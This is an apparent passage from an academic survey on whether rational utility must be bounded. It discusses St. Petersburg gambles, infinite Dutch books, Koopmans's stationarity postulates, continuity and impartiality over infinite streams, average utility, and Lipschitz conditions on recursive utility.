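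Step 3 regroups probabilities, not utilities. Probabilities are never negative and here they add up to 1, so their totals are the same in any order or grouping. Regrouping other infinite sums is often a mistake. For example, the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 or 1, depending on where one puts the brackets.

Step 3 assumes that an agent should be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same chances of the same prizes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give a reason to doubt this in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*. They extend Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent betting to gambles with unbounded prizes. In the extended theory, a coherent agent that gives the St. Petersburg gamble an infinite value can't be indifferent between all gambles with the same chances of the same prizes. Someone who accepts this can reject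 step 3. This doesn't help Lin, though, because her argument never assumes that tickets A and B are equally good.

### Ties, and prizes in both directions

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to say that all gambles of this kind are equally good. Improving every part of such a gamble then leaves its value unchanged, so the second assumption is false. A later version of the proof deals with this by weakening that assumption to require only that a mixture doesn't get worse when each of its parts is replaced with something at least as good. The proof then also needs transitivity and the assumption that a mixture of a better gamble and a worse one always lies strictly between the two in value.

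1. Let L give 0 good periods with a chance of 1/3, 1 with a chance of 2/9, 3 with a chance of 4/27, 9 with a chance of 8/81, and so on. Each chance is two-thirds of the one before.
2. Replace the stream with one good period by the empty stream. This can't make L better, and it raises the chance of the empty stream to 5/9.
3. Pair each remaining prize with an equal chance of the empty stream. The pairs use up 4/9 of the 5/9 and leave 1/9. Each pair is an even chance of a prize or nothing, which is at least as good as a prize one-third the size for certain. Replace each pair with that smaller prize, and call the result M. It gives 0 good periods with a chance of 1/9, 1 with a chance of 8/27, 3 with a chance of 16/81, and so on. By transitivity, L is at least as good as M.
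4. But L is the same as a 3/4 chance of M and a 1/4 chance of the empty stream. For example, the chance of one good period is 3/4 × 8/27, or 2/9. M is better than the empty stream, so L must be worse than M, which contradicts step 3.

An agent that treats all gambles with infinite expected value as equally good must therefore give up the assumption about mixtures. It must be indifferent between M and a 3/4 chance of M. Worse, if it faces a 1% chance of a St. Petersburg game and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture, it has no reason to prefer a 99% chance of the game and a 1% chance of the torture.

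The problem is worse if streams can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 1 good period, a 1/4 chance of 3 bad ones, a 1/8 chance of 9 good ones, a 1/16 chance of 27 bad ones, and so on, where one bad period exactly cancels one good one. Group the outcomes in pairs, starting with the first two. Given that one of those two occurs, there is a 2/3 chance of 1 good period and a 1/3 chance of 3 bad ones, for an expected value of 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. The next pair has an expected value of −3, and all later pairs are negative too, so every pair is worse than the empty stream.

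We can instead leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. The first part is 1 good period for certain. The next has a 2/3 chance of 3 bad periods and a 1/3 chance of 9 good ones, for an expected value of −2 + 3 = 1. The pairs after that have expected values of 9, 81, and so on. Every part is at least as good as one good period, so the same gamble seems to be both no better than the empty stream and at least as good as one good period.

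This contradiction requires much weaker assumptions than the previous one. Besides transitivity, it uses a rule that compares each part of a mixture only with a single sure stream. If every part is at least as good as that stream, so is the whole mixture, and likewise for "at least as bad". An agent with only good prizes could satisfy this rule by ranking all infinitely valuable gambles as tied at the top. But when prizes can be good or bad, this gamble has no acceptable place in the ranking.

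### Must beliefs allow every infinite mixture?

Some readers of these proofs reject the assumption that any infinite list of gambles can be mixed to form another gamble. Fishburn and Wakker had already limited which gambles an agent must rank, whereas here the limit applies to the agent's beliefs. An agent with unbounded utility might think large prizes so unlikely that every gamble it considers has a finite expected utility. If we mix finitely many such gambles, or update them on any event with a positive probability, their expected utilities remain finite. An infinite mixture of them need not have a finite expected utility, and the gamble L does not.

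The countable sure-thing principle holds within such a collection. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each event on the list, weighted by the events' probabilities. If B does at least as well as A given every event, B's overall expected utility is at least as high as A's. So an agent can have unbounded utility and still satisfy the countable principle, provided that it never has to rank a gamble like Lin's tickets.

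It is less clear whether an agent can have such beliefs. Someone who cares about the number of happy people in the world may try to estimate it and find that the probabilities don't fall fast enough. The defender can reply that a game with a million tosses is easy to describe but may be extremely unlikely to exist. This is a reasonable claim about the world, but it leaves open what the agent would prefer if it came to think otherwise. If the agent has a preference in that case too, the proofs apply.

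A stricter proposal allows only finitely many outcomes in each decision. But parents deciding how to bring up a child face infinitely many possible outcomes if the child might later face any of infinitely many decisions, each with its own finite set of outcomes. The most drastic response is to stop ranking probability distributions and describe uncertainty some other way, but nobody who suggests this has a detailed replacement.

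Another reply allows the gambles but restricts the principle. On this view, the countable principle is sound for ordinary gambles but should not apply to those that, like the St. Petersburg gamble, are better than each of their possible outcomes. Rules that work in finite cases often need adjusting in infinite ones, and every theory has difficulty with the St. Petersburg gamble.

The restriction removes the contradiction from Lin's preferences, but it doesn't save her the $50 or give her a reason to ignore her better-informed friend. It also doesn't cover the gamble with both good and bad prizes. Some of its results are far better than any plausible value for the whole gamble, and others are far worse, so the gamble isn't better than everything it could yield. To cover this case, the exception would have to be wider, and it would then no longer rest on the idea that resolving the gamble always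 disappoints.

### Infinite Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one for any agent with unbounded utility. Lopez-Wild restates McGee's bets, which depend on when a fair coin first lands tails, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. The first few are below, with gains and losses in units of utility.

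| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total from all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −1 |

In the last row, a loss of 80 on bet 5 cancels the gain of 80, and the pattern continues without end. Every bet has an expected value of 1. Bet 2, for instance, has a 1/2 chance of losing 4 and a 1/4 chance of winning 12. The first n bets together have an expected value of n, but an agent that takes the whole infinite sequence of bets is certain to lose 1.

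A bound on utility prevents this. As Lopez-Wild explains, if the running totals always stay between two fixed numbers, their expected values must approach the expected value of the whole set. McGee's running totals have no such limits, because the largest possible win grows with each bet. McGee thought that with infinitely many bets and unbounded utility there is no rational plan of action, though he also found it hard to believe that utility must be bounded. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay that uses McGee's argument to support a bound, compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which gives different answers depending on how one groups its terms, though nobody concludes from this that there is a largest integer.

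Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, want to keep unbounded utility because of an example. They imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a certain dollar if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem perfectly coherent to them, and someone with those preferences must have unbounded utility.

"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" answers McGee with a story that involves no probabilities. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any of them. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever else Eve takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, since one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece. Yet if she takes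 them all, she must leave. Nothing in the story requires unbounded utility. So an infinite set of deals can be bad as a whole even if each deal in it is good. An agent offered all of McGee's bets at once should accept some finite number of them. There is no best choice, because a larger finite number is always better, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none.

This seems to me a good answer to McGee, but it is less effective against Lin's story, as Russell and Isaacs point out. Every selection Eve could make is worse than some other selection, so we can hardly blame her for choosing one she could have improved on. Lin has only three plans to choose from, and staying at home is not certain to turn out worse than either of the others. In her story, only the list of possible results for a ticket is infinite.

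Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a case with only two choices. A lottery has fixed the values of two tickets, each worth some power of two, so that each ticket always looks better to someone who knows the other's value. If ticket A is worth $4, for example, ticket B is worth $8 with a chance of 3/7 and $2 with a chance of 4/7, an average of about $4.57. The player learns A's value and may pay a cent to receive B's value minus A's. The player then forgets A's value, learns B's, and may pay a cent to receive A's value minus B's. Each payment looks worthwhile when the player makes it, but the two differences cancel and the player loses two cents.

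They think the player is rational but unlucky, because the player can't bind their future self to a plan. They accept that the player's preferences are strange, since someone who can choose which ticket's value to learn can also control which ticket they will prefer. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we shouldn't excuse a decision rule on the grounds that it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, and shows that this excuse would affect several other debates in decision theory. Russell and Isaacs object that the excuse has nothing to do with infinity. If it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who violate Savage's principle with only two possible events, and then a central argument for expected utility fails as well.

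### Infinitely better outcomes without unbounded ones

The countable principle implies that utility must be bounded only if we also assume the Archimedean axiom, a form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which rules out any outcome that is infinitely better than another. Russell (2020) drops this axiom in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*. He proves that a complete and transitive ranking of gambles satisfies the countable principle exactly when we can represent each outcome by a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, and compare gambles by the expected values of these numbers in lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The expected value of the first number decides the comparison unless there is a tie, in which case the second decides, and so on.

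Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who might go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She thinks the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. Between two gambles, she chooses the one with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only if those chances are equal. She prefers a 2% chance of the aquarium and otherwise staying at home to a 1% chance of the aquarium and a 99% chance of the park. No single utility number for each outcome can represent these preferences, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium beats the park for certain. But Maggie avoids Lin's problem, because the two numbers she uses, the chance of the aquarium and the chance of the park, are both bounded, so she can't construct a St. Petersburg gamble from either.

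The countable principle instead rules out any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last. One gamble is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of it, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is at least as good as getting the other for certain. From such a sequence we could build a gamble that is better than each of its outcomes. Replacing every outcome with a copy of the gamble would then improve every part, so by the principle the result would be better than the original gamble. But a mixture of copies of a gamble is the same gamble, so the gamble would be better than itself.

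An outcome that is infinitely better than another is also at least twice as good, so the principle forbids an endless series of outcomes that are each infinitely better than the last. It allows an endless series in which each outcome is infinitely worse than the last. An agent could give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever, as long as each day's value is bounded, but it couldn't give each day absolute priority over the day before. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and say they have no hope of supporting it by intuition.

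An agent that adds up good periods without discounting violates the principle even if infinite values are allowed, because its streams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on good periods are each twice as good as the last. So does Methuselah, unless he thinks some finite number of extra years is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences. They are also uneasy about McGee's example of an agent with bounded utility who would give up a thousand years of happiness, if they began late enough, for a chocolate bar today. They conclude that it is reasonable to be suspicious of the countable principle, although they still think the arguments for it are among the best in decision theory.

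## Koopmans's postulates and continuity over streams

The arguments for a bound discussed so far all depend on gambles. Tjalling Koopmans's theory of streams involves no risk, because the agent knows what every period will bring and only has to rank the streams. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) proved that, at least for broad classes of streams, impatience, the preference for having good things sooner, follows from simple postulates about a utility function over endless consumption. Bounded utility appears in the theory both as a postulate and as a consequence that he did not foresee.

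### The five postulates

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, part of an online history of economic thought, sets out the postulates one by one:

- **Continuity.** Streams that are close together have similar utilities. Koopmans took the distance between two streams to be the largest gap between them in any single period.
- **Sensitivity.** The first period matters. At least one change to its outcome, with everything later held fixed, changes the utility of the stream.
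- **Separability.** The ranking of first outcomes doesn't depend on what follows them, and the ranking of continuations doesn't depend on what came first.
- **Stationarity.** If we delay two streams by one period and put the same outcome in front of both, their order stays the same.
- **Best and worst streams.** Some stream is at least as good as all the others, and some stream is at least as bad.

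Stationarity is the most contested of these postulates. Bastianello and Faro (2020), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, illustrate it with a PhD candidate who is indifferent between two job offers. One university pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. A new law then moves the start of the academic year from September to October and gives every new professor 7 for September. Under stationarity, the candidate must still be indifferent. People often violate this postulate, and economists have developed other forms of discounting to describe their choices.

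Separability and stationarity lead to the Koopmans equation. Let u(c) be the utility of the stream that starts with c and goes on with an arbitrary fixed continuation. By separability, two first outcomes with the same u are interchangeable before any continuation. By stationarity, two continuations with the same utility are interchangeable after any first outcome. The utility of a stream therefore depends only on u(c) and the utility of the rest, as the equation requires.

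The discounted sum needs one more condition, that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on anything later. Becker and Boyd report that John Hicks objected to this kind of independence because he thought that what a person would give up now for more consumption in some later year should depend on how much they will have in the years around it. If we accept the condition, stationarity extends it to every later pair of neighbouring periods, and utility becomes a weighted sum in which each period's weight is a fixed multiple δ of the one before.

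Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a short proof that δ must be less than 1. Let R be the utility of a stream that repeats one outcome, worth u, for ever. If we delay this stream by one period and put the same outcome in front, we get the same stream, so R = u + δR. With δ = 1, every outcome would have to be worth zero, so the first period would not matter.

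With δ = 2, R would equal −u. Suppose a day with cake is worth 1 and a day with bread is worth 0. Cake for T days followed by bread for ever is then worth 1 + 2 + 4 + …, or 2ᵀ − 1, so each extra day of cake makes the stream better. But cake for ever is worth −1, which is worse than bread for ever. An agent with these preferences has no best stream, because the value of a finite run of cake grows without limit. Koopmans's last postulate therefore excludes these preferences.

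### Whether the bound is assumed

The 1960 theorem assumes a bound on stream utility, because its last postulate requires every stream's utility to lie between those of the worst stream and the best. The HET Website's account labels this postulate "Boundedness".

Bleichrodt and colleagues find the role of this premise unclear, partly because Koopmans never specified which streams the agent has to rank. He may have meant to choose a very good stream and a very bad one, and to keep only the streams ranked between them. But those streams would not include every combination of their periods' outcomes, which the standard theorems for deriving a sum of utilities require. The alternative is that there is a best and a worst level of consumption, and the best and worst streams repeat them for ever. Period utility is then bounded from the start.

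Koopmans speculated that his result might extend to more streams if he dropped this postulate. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that utility must be bounded even without it. Their agent ranks all streams of non-negative amounts of money, always prefers more to less, and uses the discounted sum wherever that sum is finite. They also assume, as Koopmans did throughout, that the values of U fill an interval. Now suppose that u has no upper bound.

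1. Some streams then have an infinite discounted sum. Call these divergent, and the others convergent.
2. Every divergent stream is better than every convergent one. We can lower the outcomes of a divergent stream until its sum equals that of any convergent stream we like, and lowering outcomes makes a stream worse.
3. There is no best convergent stream, because a larger first outcome improves any of them and leaves the sum finite.
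4. There is no worst divergent stream, because we can slightly lower one of its positive outcomes and leave the sum infinite.
5. The utilities of convergent streams therefore fill the lower part of the interval but have no highest value, and those of divergent streams fill the upper part but have no lowest value. No stream has the utility at which the two parts meet, so there is a gap after all.

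This contradiction does not show that the agent's preferences are unreasonable. We would expect someone with unbounded period utility to rank every divergent stream above every convergent one. The contradiction comes from the extra assumption that both groups fit onto one scale without gaps. The bound depends on this assumption, but continuity in Koopmans's sense doesn't guarantee it. On his measure of distance, no gradual path leads from a stream with a maximum to one whose outcomes grow without limit, so utility could jump between them.

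### Continuity when each period has a ceiling

If the outcomes available in each period form a compact set, every utility function over streams that is continuous in the product topology is bounded, and the other postulates aren't needed to show this. In the product topology, streams converge if the outcomes in each period converge. For amounts of consumption, a compact range is one that has finite end points and includes both of them, such as 0 to 100.

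To prove this, suppose there were streams with utilities above 1, above 2, above 3, and so on.

1. Their first outcomes all lie between 0 and 100, so infinitely many of these streams have first outcomes that converge to some number. Keep those streams and discard the rest.
2. Among the streams that remain, infinitely many have second outcomes that converge. Keep those, then do the same for the third period, and so on.
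3. Take one stream from the first list, a later one from the second list, a still later one from the third, and so on. The outcomes of this sequence converge in every period, so the sequence converges to some stream.
4. That stream has a finite utility, and by continuity the utilities in the sequence must approach it. But they also grow without limit, which is a contradiction.

The same argument bounds utility from below. The range can also differ between periods, say 0 to 100 in the first, 0 to 110 in the second and 0 to 121 in the third. Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, use such varying ranges in a model of economic growth. An economy's initial capital limits what it can consume in each later period, so the streams it can achieve form a compact set. A continuous utility function has a maximum on such a set, so an optimal saving plan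 exists.

The result adds little if an agent's utility is a discounted sum and each period's utility has the same bounded range, because the total is then already capped. It matters more for an agent who cares about duration. Suppose each period is either good or empty, and consider a sequence of streams in which the first has one good period followed by empty ones, the second has two, the third has three, and so on. These streams converge to the stream that is good in every period, so their utilities must approach a finite number. The value of adding one more good period must therefore approach zero, even though the argument doesn't assume a discount factor.

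This isn't a strong argument against someone who thinks the millionth good year adds as much as the first. That person has no reason to accept that a million good years followed by nothing are close in value to good years forever. The two streams are close in the product topology because they differ only after a million years, but the dispute is about whether such late differences matter.

### Late prizes

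If outcomes have no ceiling, the proof from compactness does not apply, and the discounted sum has a more specific problem with continuity in the product topology. Let period utility equal consumption, let δ be 0.95, and consider streams that each contain a single prize whose size exactly offsets the delay. The prize is 1 unit in period 1, about 160 in period 100, and more than 10²² in period 1,000. Each stream has a discounted sum of 1.

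As the prize moves to later periods, the streams converge to the empty stream, which has utility 0, but their own utility never falls below 1. The discounted sum is therefore discontinuous. The same happens with any unbounded, continuous period utility that starts at zero, since there is always some outcome worth 1/δⁿ⁻¹ to put in period n. If period utility never exceeds 1, a prize in period n adds at most δⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so moving the prize later no longer produces a discontinuity.

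Beals and Koopmans give this example for period utilities such as the square root of consumption. They keep these utilities by requiring less continuity. In their model, growth slows as capital accumulates, so the discounted sum converges on every stream the economy can achieve and is continuous on the set of streams achievable from any given initial capital. The late prizes make the sum discontinuous only if we combine the streams achievable from all initial amounts of capital into one set.

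A single stream can also contain all the prizes, with 1 unit in period 1, the period-2 prize in period 2, and so on. Its discounted sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so it has no finite utility, whether or not we assume continuity. With δ = 1/2, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the discount weights halve each period, as the probabilities do in the St. Petersburg gamble. But the owner of this stream receives every prize, while a gambler receives only one, which always falls short of the gamble's supposed value. It isn't strange for such a stream to be better than any stream with a finite sum, and the only difficulty is that no real number can represent its value.

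### Utilities that are continuous and unbounded

Continuity over all streams does not by itself require utility to be bounded. Suppose an agent cares only about consumption in the first period, so U = c₁. This utility is unbounded, but it is continuous in the product topology because streams that converge in every period also converge in the first.

This agent violates stationarity, because it is indifferent between any two streams that start with the same outcome. But other unbounded examples satisfy it. Let u(c) = c/(1 + c), which is always below 1, and let U be the discounted sum with δ = 0.95, which is always below 20. The function V = 1/(20 − U) orders streams the same way as U, so it satisfies stationarity, separability and sensitivity. It is also continuous in the product topology and satisfies a Koopmans equation, V = 1/(1 − u(c) + 0.95/y), where y is the value of V for the rest of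 the stream. But V has no upper bound. A stream with constant consumption c has V = (1 + c)/20, so doubling a large constant consumption nearly doubles its utility.

The late prizes show that period utility must be bounded on the scale where periods add up. This doesn't restrict V, which is on a different scale. V fails only the last of Koopmans's five postulates, because every stream has a better one.

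We can also keep an unbounded additive utility by measuring the distance between streams as Koopmans did in 1960, by their largest difference in any period. When period utility equals consumption, two streams that never differ by more than 0.01 in any period have discounted sums that differ by at most 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. The discounted sum is therefore continuous over all streams of bounded consumption, even though it has no upper bound, since constant streams of 1, 2 and 3 units are worth 20, 40 and 60, and so on. The streams with late prizes don't break continuity because they don't approach the empty stream. The stream with a prize in period 1,000 is more than 10²² units away from it, and those with later prizes are further away.

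Bastianello and Faro use the product topology but require continuity only among streams that stay within the same compact set of outcomes. Each stream must stay within some compact set, though different streams may need different sets. They prove that their postulates hold exactly when the agent ranks streams by a discounted sum with a continuous period utility, which may be unbounded. The late prizes eventually leave every compact set, so the continuity postulate never applies to the whole sequence. Hosoya's condition for gambles avoids a bound in the same way.

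### Discounting with unbounded utility

Both of these solutions leave out every stream in which consumption grows for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues let the agent rank many of those streams as well. Their agent must rank every stream that is constant from some period onwards, and may rank any others that satisfy two conditions:

- **Constant equivalence.** The stream is exactly as good as some constant stream.
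- **Tail robustness.** If the stream is better than a constant stream, it remains better when we replace everything after period T with that constant stream, for every late enough T. If it is worse, it remains worse.

The stream with all the late prizes is better than every constant stream, so constant equivalence excludes it. Tail robustness deals with streams that swing back and forth. Suppose a stream's outcomes are worth +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on after discounting, so that the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If an agent considers this stream exactly as good as the empty one, it is worse than a constant stream with a total of 1/2. But cutting it off after any odd-numbered period and continuing with that constant stream gives a total slightly more than 1, which is better than 1/2. Giving the stream some other finite value doesn't help, because the running total keeps crossing at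 least one level near that value.

This theory requires continuity only over streams that are constant after some fixed period. Together with stationarity, sensitivity and the condition on trade-offs between the first two periods, these assumptions hold exactly when the agent ranks its streams by a discounted sum that is always finite. Period utility is continuous and can be bounded or unbounded. The agent can rank all the streams with a single late prize, since each is constant after the prize. The assumptions don't require the utilities of these streams to approach that of the empty stream.

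When consumption can grow, tail robustness reduces to an inequality. Suppose consumption can grow by up to 10% a period, the discount factor is 0.95, and period utility is consumption to the power s. The fastest-growing stream has a finite sum of discounted utility exactly when 0.95 × 1.1ˢ is less than 1. With s = 1 the sum diverges. With s = 1/2 the product is about 0.996, so the sum converges, though very slowly. An agent with square-root utility can therefore rank every stream that grows by no more than 10% a period, even though consumption and period utility are both unbounded.

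Wakker's unbounded version of Savage's theory also restricts what the agent has to rank, but the restriction is easier to justify for streams. An economy can grow only so fast from the capital it has, and Becker and Boyd argue that we can ignore streams that no feasible plan can achieve. But this justification depends on how much growth is feasible. If 10% growth forever is feasible, an agent with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.95 can't rank all the plans open to it.

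### What continuity costs in impartiality

Many people who reject discounting want an impartial ranking, in which swapping the outcomes of two periods doesn't change how good a stream is. They usually also accept strong Pareto, under which a stream improves if one period gets better and none gets worse. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking satisfies both conditions (recounted in Nakamura 2026, *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*).

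In the product topology, a short proof shows that impartiality, continuity and strong Pareto conflict. If a stream has one good period and that period is moved later and later, the resulting streams converge to the empty stream. Impartiality makes all these streams equally good, so by continuity the empty stream must be equally good too, which violates strong Pareto. Unlike the argument with late prizes, this one doesn't require the good to grow as it is delayed.

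This proof fails under Koopmans's measure of distance, because each of these streams stays at a distance of 1 from the empty stream. Diamond's result still holds, and the undiscounted sum illustrates the difficulty. Consider a stream worth 1/n in each of n periods and 0 in all others. As n grows, its largest gap from the empty stream shrinks to zero while its total stays at 1, so the sum is discontinuous under this measure too.

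In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and asked only for a utility function, a rule that gives each stream a real number. They showed that no such function can cover all streams, be impartial and satisfy strong Pareto, even if each period has only two possible values, good or bad.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, one for each period. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream in which a period is good exactly when its fraction is less than r.
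2. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream with one bad period made good. By strong Pareto, it has a higher utility than S(r).
3. Now take a larger number s. Every good period in S(r) is also good in S(s), which has infinitely many more. By impartiality, it doesn't matter which bad period we improved to get S⁺(r), so we can choose one that is good in S(s). Then S(s) is better than S⁺(r), again by strong Pareto.
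4. Each r therefore has its own interval of numbers, from the utility of S(r) to that of S⁺(r), and none of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction that lies in no other. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

So an impartial agent that satisfies strong Pareto has no utility function over all streams, and the question of whether it is bounded doesn't arise. Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions are known to exist, but only through a proof that gives no way to construct one.

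If the agent needs to rank only some of the streams, a utility function is possible again, and it can be unbounded. For example, when every stream has finitely many good periods, counting them gives a utility function that is impartial, satisfies strong Pareto and has no upper limit. Koopmans recommended a similar restriction in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, after concluding that no utility function over all consumption paths could be neutral about timing and also satisfy his other postulates. He took the idea from Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving, which added up, without discounting, how far each period falls short of the best attainable level, called bliss. Only paths with a finite total shortfall are eligible, and the others are clearly worse. Utility on this scale can't exceed zero, but it has no lower limit, because any number of periods can fall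 short.

### Average utility

An agent can also keep impartiality by weakening strong Pareto, as it does when it ranks streams by their long-run average. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, derive this rule without assuming continuity. They begin with periodic streams, which repeat a finite block of outcomes forever. The agent must rank these completely and consistently, and must not care about the order of outcomes within a block. If two blocks of equal length share an outcome in the same position, replacing it in both with the same new outcome must not change which block is better. Enough repetitions of a better block must also outweigh any fixed disadvantage elsewhere in the cycle.

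Theories of finite streams usually need continuity to measure utility precisely. Periodic streams make continuity unnecessary, because we can adjust how often an outcome occurs. Suppose a good period is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Alternating between them gives an average of 1/2, and three good periods in every four give 3/4. If an agent is indifferent between a constant stream of mediocre periods and a stream with three good periods in every four, a mediocre period is worth 3/4.

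Period utility can be unbounded in this theory. The agent can even rank some streams whose outcomes grow without limit. For example, a stream worth 2 in period 4, 4 in period 16, 8 in period 64 and so on, and 0 in every other period, has an average of 0 because the gaps grow faster than the prizes. Stream utility is unbounded if constant streams can be arbitrarily good, but a longer run of good periods can't make it unbounded, because an average can't exceed the best period.

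The average satisfies the Koopmans equation only trivially. The first period makes no difference, so W returns the utility of the rest of the stream, and Becker and Boyd point out that the sensitivity postulate exists to exclude such cases. Li and Wakker accept that any finite number of generations becomes negligible. According to the HET Website, sensitivity is an ethical condition as well as a mathematical one, since without it a planner could starve the first generation to improve the lives of all later ones. With the average, the planner could starve the first thousand generations to improve each later one by one-millionth.

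Nakamura keeps continuity under Koopmans's measure of distance and requires a stream to rank higher only when every period improves by at least some fixed amount. A stream worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is better than the empty stream in every period, but the gains shrink towards zero, so the average ranks the two as equal. When no period is worth more than 1, the discounted total is capped at 20 for δ = 0.95, 100 for δ = 0.99 and 1,000 for δ = 0.999. Nakamura shows that if we divide each total by its cap and let δ approach 1, the result approaches the average wherever the average exists. A million good periods followed by nothing never total more than a million, while the cap grows without limit, so their share of it falls to zero.

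Some streams have no long-run average, even if every period is either good or bad. One example has one good period, then 10 bad ones, 100 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and so on. If good periods count as 1 and bad ones as 0, the running average rises to about 0.91 by the end of each good stretch and falls to about 0.09 by the end of each bad one. Li and Wakker leave such streams unranked. Nakamura extends the ranking to all streams of bounded utility, but the axioms allow a range of values for a stream like this one, and different extensions can rank it differently.

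## Lipschitz conditions on recursive utility

Koopmans began with an agent's ranking of streams and derived an aggregator W from it. In *Optimal growth with many consumers*, Lucas and Stokey (1984) instead took W as given and solved the Koopmans equation, U(stream) = W(first outcome, U(rest of stream)), for the function U.

The reversal makes it easier to study agents who don't discount at a constant rate. Constant rates lead to odd results in models with many households. As Becker and Boyd explain, the most patient household ends up with all the capital, while the others consume nothing and spend their wages servicing debt. This need not happen if a household's impatience depends on how much it consumes. An aggregator with this property is much easier to write down than a utility function over whole streams. Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson proposed such an aggregator in 1964, and the corresponding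 utility function has no explicit formula.

But an equation can have no solution or several. Lucas and Stokey needed conditions on W that guarantee exactly one solution, and their conditions also make U bounded.

### Repeated substitution

We start by guessing that every stream is worth 0. If we put this guess into the right-hand side of the equation, a stream is worth W(c₁, 0). A second substitution gives W(c₁, W(c₂, 0)), a third gives W(c₁, W(c₂, W(c₃, 0))), and so on. Each substitution includes one more period of consumption.

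If W satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant d, each substitution multiplies the largest difference between two guesses by at most d, as we saw with d = 0.95.

When d is below 1, substitution is called a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one bounded solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any bounded guess. To see why there can't be two, let D be the largest gap between two bounded solutions. Substitution leaves both solutions unchanged, so the gap stays D, but it also reduces the gap to at most dD. This is possible only if D is 0, so the two solutions are the same.

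The argument also requires W(c, 0) to be bounded, because otherwise the first substitution turns the guess of 0 into an unbounded function. Let M be the largest absolute value of W(c, 0) over all outcomes c.

1. The first approximation, W(c₁, 0), is at most M in absolute value.
2. The next, W(c₁, W(c₂, 0)), differs from it by at most dM, because W(c₂, 0) is at most M away from 0. It is therefore at most M + dM.
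3. The one after that adds at most d²M, and so on.
4. The limit is at most M(1 + d + d² + …), which is M/(1 − d).

With M = 1 and d = 0.95, the bound is 20, which is also the most a discounted sum can reach at that discount factor when each period is worth at most 1. Anyone free to choose W, such as the designer of an artificial agent, can bound U by choosing a W with finite M and d less than 1.

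M can be finite even if consumption and period utility have no ceiling. Becker and Boyd discuss the aggregator W(c, v) = (v − 1)e^(−u(c)), which Epstein and Hynes introduced in 1983. Suppose u rises without limit as consumption grows, and e^(−u(0)) is 0.95. Then M and d are both 0.95, so the bound is 19. A stream with no consumption has a utility of −0.95 − 0.95² − 0.95³ − …, or −19, and the utility of very good streams approaches 0. Every period counts as a loss, and more consumption in one period reduces that period's loss and all later ones.

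A Lipschitz constant below 1 does not bound utility by itself, as we saw with W(c, v) = c + 0.95v, for which M is infinite if consumption has no ceiling. A finite M isn't enough either. The unbounded utility V = 1/(20 − U) from the discussion of continuity has the aggregator 1/(1 − u(c) + 0.95/v). This aggregator approaches 0 as v does, whatever c is, so M is 0. But its slope in v near 0 is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the Lipschitz condition fails.

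### When consumption grows

If W(c, v) = c + 0.95v, as before, and consumption grows by 3% a year, each year adds 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.9785 times as much as the year before, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9785), or about 46.5, times its initial consumption. If consumption grows by 6%, the ratio is 1.007 and the sum diverges. The sum converges only if growth is below 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%.

Lucas and Stokey's method does not cover the 3% stream, although its utility is finite. If we start from a guess of 0, about 11% of the stream's utility, or 5.3 times initial consumption, is still missing after 100 substitutions. This error shrinks to zero for any one stream as we keep substituting. But after any number of substitutions, the error has no upper bound across all streams, because streams with enough initial consumption make it as large as we like.

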